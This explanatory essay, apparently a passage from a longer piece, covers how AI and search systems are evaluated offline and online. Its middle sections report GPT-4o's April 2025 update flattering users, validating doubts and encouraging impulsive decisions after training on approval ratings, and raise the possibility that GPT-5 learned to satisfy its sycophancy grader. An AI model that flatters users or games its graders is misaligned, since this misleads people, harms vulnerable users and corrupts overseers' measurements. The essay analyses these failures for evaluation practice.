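The judge agreed only modestly with people, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.51, and its scores for American queries were 0.021 too high on average. But the experiments compare two versions on the same queries, and the judge overrated both about equally, so the average error in the difference was 0.000. In Germany, the average error in the difference was −0.004. A 0.25% change in a score that cannot exceed 1 is at most 0.0025, so in a German experiment sensitive enough to detect that change, the judge's error could look like a real effect.

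An earlier paper, *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025), reports that Pinterest still used human labels for experiments that changed its relevance ranking model, to avoid possible bias from the LLM judge.

### Whether a better score predicts a better outcome

A judge can measure relevance accurately even if small gains in relevance do not help users. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a team can release changes based on test scores alone only if gains on the test have predicted gains in use across many earlier changes. Medical researchers face the same problem when a blood marker correlates with survival but a drug that improves the marker does not help patients live longer.

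Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, uses the example of a customer-support agent. The offline test measures how often its replies resolve a ticket correctly. The online outcome is how often customers get their problem solved without being passed to a person or making contact again within a week. If both kinds of effect follow a normal distribution, the prediction for a new change is

expected online effect = average online effect + b × (offline gain − average offline gain)

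b = Cov(offline, online) / [ Var(true offline gains) + Var(noise in the new test) ]

In his example, true offline gains average 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 2, and online effects average 0.05 points with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true offline gains explain 60% of the variance in online effects, and the new test has a standard error of 1 point. These values make b about 0.093 and give the results below.

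| Measured offline gain | Expected online effect | Chance that the change does not help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | +0.05 points | 41% |
| 2 points | +0.19 points | 19% |
| 3 points | +0.28 points | 10% |
| 4 points | +0.38 points | 4% |

To keep that chance below 5%, the team would need a measured gain of about 3.8 points. Even with an unlimited number of test tasks, it would still need 2.8 points, because offline gains predict online effects imperfectly. If offline gains explained just 10% of the variance in online effects, the team would need a gain of more than 9 points even with no measurement error, and gains that large would almost never occur.

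Studies differ on how closely test scores track results in real use. Schultzberg analysed 183 changes from a public archive of experiments by the media site Upworthy and found a weak relationship, although the measurements of both were precise. Under his rule, every change would have gone to an online experiment. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports a stronger relationship for a system that proposes product strategies. A model's overall scores for the strategies had a correlation of 0.67 with their online results, and its correctness scores had a correlation of 0.74. The two studies cover such different products that a support team cannot infer from either result what to expect from its own test.

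The accuracy of such predictions is also easy to overstate. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that published collections of web-page experiments contain mostly successful changes. A judge that always picks the new page is therefore right 75% to 85% of the time, but its answers don't help anyone decide between the two pages.

### The ChatGPT update that users preferred

An online experiment can also mislead a team if it measures the wrong outcome. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

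The offline tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. In the online experiment, OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. The small group of users who tried the new model liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that these users were also more likely to come back each day.

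Some of the expert testers who try out each model before release said that this one's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh their impression against favorable numbers. It launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it now calls wrong. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, OpenAI launched the model despite a specific warning about sycophancy.

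The experiment probably measured users' preferences correctly. The trouble was that OpenAI treated those preferences as a sign of good answers:

total error = sampling error + (what the test measures − what the team wants to know)

Suppose 55% of users prefer the new model's answer in 100,000 comparisons. The 95% margin of error is 0.3 points, and ten million comparisons would reduce it to 0.03. Neither sample would show whether the preferred answers were honest. A larger sample reduces only the sampling error, so a team that treats preference as evidence of honesty can become more confident in a wrong conclusion.

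The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Because OpenAI trained the model to win approval and then tested it partly by approval, a good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved.

OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the Sunday night after release and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. This removed only part of the problem if, as chief executive Sam Altman said, "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavior problems even when the experiments look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase and said it would give hands-on testing more weight.

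OpenAI's later measurements suggest that sycophancy could have been measured earlier. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on prepared conversations fell by 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early online experiments, sycophancy in a random sample of responses fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The similarity between the offline and online results is encouraging, but OpenAI also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training. If the same grader produced both sets of results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to satisfy that grader. OpenAI does not report how often people agreed with the grader.

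In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it was working to measure long-term usefulness and "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It still tracks how often people return. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Faults that Claude's evaluations missed

In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI had deliberately changed the model. Anthropic's Claude got worse in August 2025 because of faults in the systems that run it, and users noticed before Anthropic's evaluations showed the decline. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults.

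On August 5, Anthropic's servers began sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to machines set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share on August 29, and it reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. On August 25, a configuration error caused some models to start inserting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or writing obvious syntax errors in code. A software change that week also exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

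About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong machines. A fault in a small share of requests can affect many users, since someone who sends 45 requests, each with an independent 0.8% risk, has a 30% chance of being affected. In practice the risks were not independent, because once a request had gone to the wrong machine, follow-up requests tended to go there too. Some people therefore had a string of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

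An average over all traffic would have hidden most of the effect of the misrouting. Suppose Claude normally succeeds at 90% of tasks, and misrouting a request lowers its chance of success by 20 points. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall rate falls by 0.16 points, and a before-and-after comparison would need about 555,000 graded tasks per period to detect the fall reliably. If 16% are affected, the rate falls by 3.2 points, and about 1,600 tasks per period would be enough. Comparing results by machine type would reveal the problem much sooner.

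Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks failed. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can still succeed. The evaluations were noisy, and the company did not run them continuously on the systems that served customers. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints began in early August, but they looked like ordinary variation until late that month. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously in production.

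Claude Code had similar trouble in spring 2026, this time because of changes to the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three of them.

| Change | Intended benefit | What went wrong | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Faster answers | Users found the agent less intelligent | March 4 – April 7 |
| Deleting old reasoning after an idle hour | Faster return to old sessions | A bug deleted it again at every turn | March 26 – April 10 |
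| Word limits in the standing instructions | Shorter answers | Coding quality fell | April 16 – April 20 |

The evaluations failed in different ways. They had shown slightly lower quality with less reasoning, but Anthropic judged the extra speed worth it. The deletion bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce. The word limits passed weeks of testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the instructions one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop.

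Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to find and fix the problems. The delay also harmed users. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and that an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to the instructions, have more of its staff use the public version, and release risky changes gradually.

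### What an online experiment can and cannot show

A randomised release would have helped with both of Anthropic's episodes. In 2026, three changes reached different users on different dates, and the result looked like a general decline. If Anthropic had randomly chosen which users received each change, it could have compared complaints and completed tasks between people with and without that change, whatever else was happening at the time. An experiment with real users also covers old sessions, strange requests and habits that nobody thought to test.

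Most experiments are short, however, and some effects take months to develop. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the April update, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy flattering answers in the first week and make a bad decision because of them in the third month. A team can look for such effects by keeping a random group on the old version for longer, but it then has to wait for the results and withhold any improvement from that group.

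Companies often measure real use by clicks, ratings and return visits, because they can record these automatically. Return visits are ambiguous, since a customer may come back because the agent was helpful or because the problem is still unsolved. To address this, Pinterest grades relevance as well as tracking clicks, and a chatbot company could grade honesty in a random sample of responses from each version.

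Rare harms are especially hard to detect. Suppose a new version raises the rate of a serious harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 users a week, and each version has 100,000 users in a one-week experiment. The team would expect 10 cases with the old version and 20 with the new one. The standard error of the difference is about √30, or 5.5 cases, so a difference of 10 would fall just short of statistical significance. With 500 million weekly users, the same increase would harm another 50,000 people every week. An experiment large enough to detect the increase reliably would have to expose people to the harm.

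### Releasing first or testing first

Some teams prefer to release quickly, watch how people use the product and run experiments. Their best argument is that a prepared test contains only the problems its makers thought of, and a good score may have little to do with what users need. Schultzberg's weak result for Upworthy supports this argument, as do both of Anthropic's episodes, in which users found faults that the tests had missed. OpenAI likewise concluded that real use helps reveal subtle changes in tone. If a team can limit a change to a few users and undo it within minutes, spending weeks on preparation may be worse than having an occasional bad release.

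Supporters of testing before release reply that without it, users have to find the failures, and some failures cannot be undone. Anthropic warns that fixing problems in response to complaints can break something else. It adds that a team without tests may need weeks to check a new model, while a team with tests can adopt one in days. OpenAI's April update strongly supports their case because the risk was already known. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. They also describe people who suffered mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT in the spring of the update. Adding users to its experiment would not have helped OpenAI if it still measured only whether they liked the answers.

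How much a team should test before release depends on how much harm a bad version could do before anyone noticed. A bad version of a shopping app might show some irrelevant results and lose some sales, so a modest offline test followed by a small experiment is reasonable. For a chatbot that people consult about suicide, the team should test for every serious harm it can anticipate and block the release if a test fails, however popular the new version is. After release, the team still needs to monitor real use for harms it did not anticipate.

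A team that has recorded the offline gain and online effect of many changes can eventually release some kinds of change based on their offline scores alone. But it then stops collecting the evidence that justified doing so, and the link between scores and outcomes may weaken without anyone noticing. Schultzberg therefore recommends running experiments on a random share of the changes that would otherwise skip them.
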